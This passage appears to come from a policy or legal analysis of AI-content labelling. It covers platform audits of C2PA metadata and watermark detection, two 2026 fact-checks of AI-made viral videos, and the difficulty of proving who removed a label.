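Several audits have measured whether platforms act on the marks. In the simplest, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials (the public name for C2PA metadata), and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a notice, in a description that viewers had to click to read. It said "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

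A single video can't show how often platforms label AI content, but Indicator ran a much larger test the same month. It published 516 AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only clips made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators.

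Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six months later Rijsbosch and colleagues posted 17 files from their ten generators. Some platforms could not take every file, so there were 59 uploads in total. The table shows the share of uploads each platform labelled.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
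|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |

Instagram seems to have improved the most. In September it labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. The samples are small, and the later team used one new account and one prompt, so a difference of two or three files between platforms isn't meaningful.

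X and TikTok labelled files from affiliated companies' tools but missed some from others. X labelled both files from Grok, its sister company's AI, but neither from CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's owner. TikTok labelled CapCut's files but missed both of OpenAI's. Only Gemini's files were labelled by every platform. IPTC attributes some of the gaps in the March test to differences in metadata. Meta AI wrote its notice in an older metadata field, which Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA, but Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's version. A developer can therefore comply fully with a marking duty and still have its files go unlabelled, because the platform's software looks for the mark in a different place.

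The testers in these audits mostly uploaded files straight from the generator. Such files are easier to label than a reposter's copy, which has usually been through another platform or a screen recorder. Rijsbosch and colleagues came closer to testing reposts by collecting posts already in circulation. They examined 400 posts that turned up under keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and judged 43 to be deep fakes under the European Commission's guidelines. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform's AI label. The deep fakes in their whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

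Platforms labelled 61 per cent of the fresh uploads and 33 per cent of the deepfakes already circulating online. Lost marks probably explain part of the gap, but some makers may have used tools that add no marks. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise by eye, so the true unlabelled share could be higher.

YouTube no longer relies only on marks. In May 2026 it introduced an internal system for detecting AI content, and the share of new posts with labels rose sharply in the following months. Creators can remove a label that this system applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal such as metadata. This is a sensible protection against false alarms, but it also lets someone who reposts a copy without its marks remove the only label that copy has.

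### The bear cub and the ship

Two fact-checks from October 2026 show how much an investigator can learn from a copy. The first, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), examined a video posted on X on September 30. The caption said that a mother bear had failed to free her cub from a motorway barrier, "then this officer stepped in". Hive's classifier rated the video 92.7 per cent likely to be AI-made. The fact-checker also uploaded a still from the video to OpenAI's Verify page, which reported a SynthID watermark.

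The watermark survived the upload to X and the capture of a single frame. It is much better evidence than Hive's score, because it points to a particular company's tools and is very unlikely to appear in a genuine photograph. But it doesn't show how the whole clip was made. The frame would also contain the mark if somebody had made a still picture with OpenAI's tools and animated it with another company's. OpenAI tells users to treat a detected mark as evidence of that signal, not as a complete history of the file.

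Nobody has shown that the bear film ever had a label. Its maker may have offered it as fiction or meant it to deceive from the start, and the watermark would be the same either way.

The ship film is closer to context stripping. On October 5 an X account called BroWire posted footage of a large ship vanishing under a wave and asked how people had crossed "this ocean with medieval technology", implying that the footage was real. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) reports no watermark. Hive rated the film 81.1 per cent likely to be AI-made and named Seedance 2, a video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as the probable source. Sightengine rated a still from it at 99 per cent.

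A reverse image search was more useful than either score. It led to a copy that an Instagram account had posted on March 14, almost seven months before BroWire's post. That copy had an AI label and a caption saying the footage was AI-generated.

But the March post was probably not the original. According to its caption, the clip had already drawn about 8.9 million views within a day. The film's creator is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the first version had a label. BroWire may have seen the Instagram notice and left it out, or found one of the many other copies and believed it. Lead Stories quotes nobody who was fooled, so the harm is uncertain too.

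### Proving who was at fault

An investigator with only a reposted copy can now often establish that AI made it, and sometimes which company's tool was used. If the signed metadata survives, she may also learn which model made it and when. She can't learn the creator's name, and OpenAI tells users of its checking tool not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual from a result.

The developer may know more than its public tool shows. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact description of each generated picture in an internal database, so that Google could match a later copy to it. If a company linked such a database to its accounts, a court might order it to name the user who made a clip. But in a case of context stripping, that user told the truth about the clip, and the developer's records would not identify the reposter.

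A watermark could help preserve a creator's declaration that her film is a parody, although an ordinary watermark doesn't itself indicate satire. It can point to a manifest stored elsewhere that contains the declaration, and this pointer would survive if a platform removed the metadata. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft report by Jessica Young and eleven co-authors, modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. According to The Decoder, only 20 gave high-confidence results, and linking a watermark to a manifest was one of the two ways to get such a result. The stored declaration would help a satirist prove that she had labelled the work before anyone copied it.

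The hardest thing to prove is who removed a label, and the type of label makes a large difference. Missing metadata is almost worthless as evidence against a reposter, because all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed it automatically. A missing caption is little better, because a download never includes one. A missing on-screen notice is stronger evidence. If the satirist's original has a strip along the bottom and the copy ends just above it, comparing the two shows that somebody cropped the picture, which is good evidence of knowledge in a defamation case. An on-screen label is therefore worth having even if someone removes it.

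The comparison shows that someone cropped the film, but not who. A reposter can say that the clip was already cropped when he received it. To rebut that, a claimant needs the earliest cropped copy and the records of the account that uploaded it, which usually only the platform has. The Harris video was unusually easy in this respect because Musk's post linked to the labelled original.

Proving a breach by a developer has the opposite difficulty, because an authority can't tell from an unmarked copy whether the developer failed to add a mark or the mark was lost later. The authority would have to generate a new file with the same tool and inspect it before anyone uploaded it, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. To test a platform, it would have to upload a file whose marks it had already checked. Both tests cost little and can show that a company generally neglects its duty, but not what happened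 to the clip in dispute.
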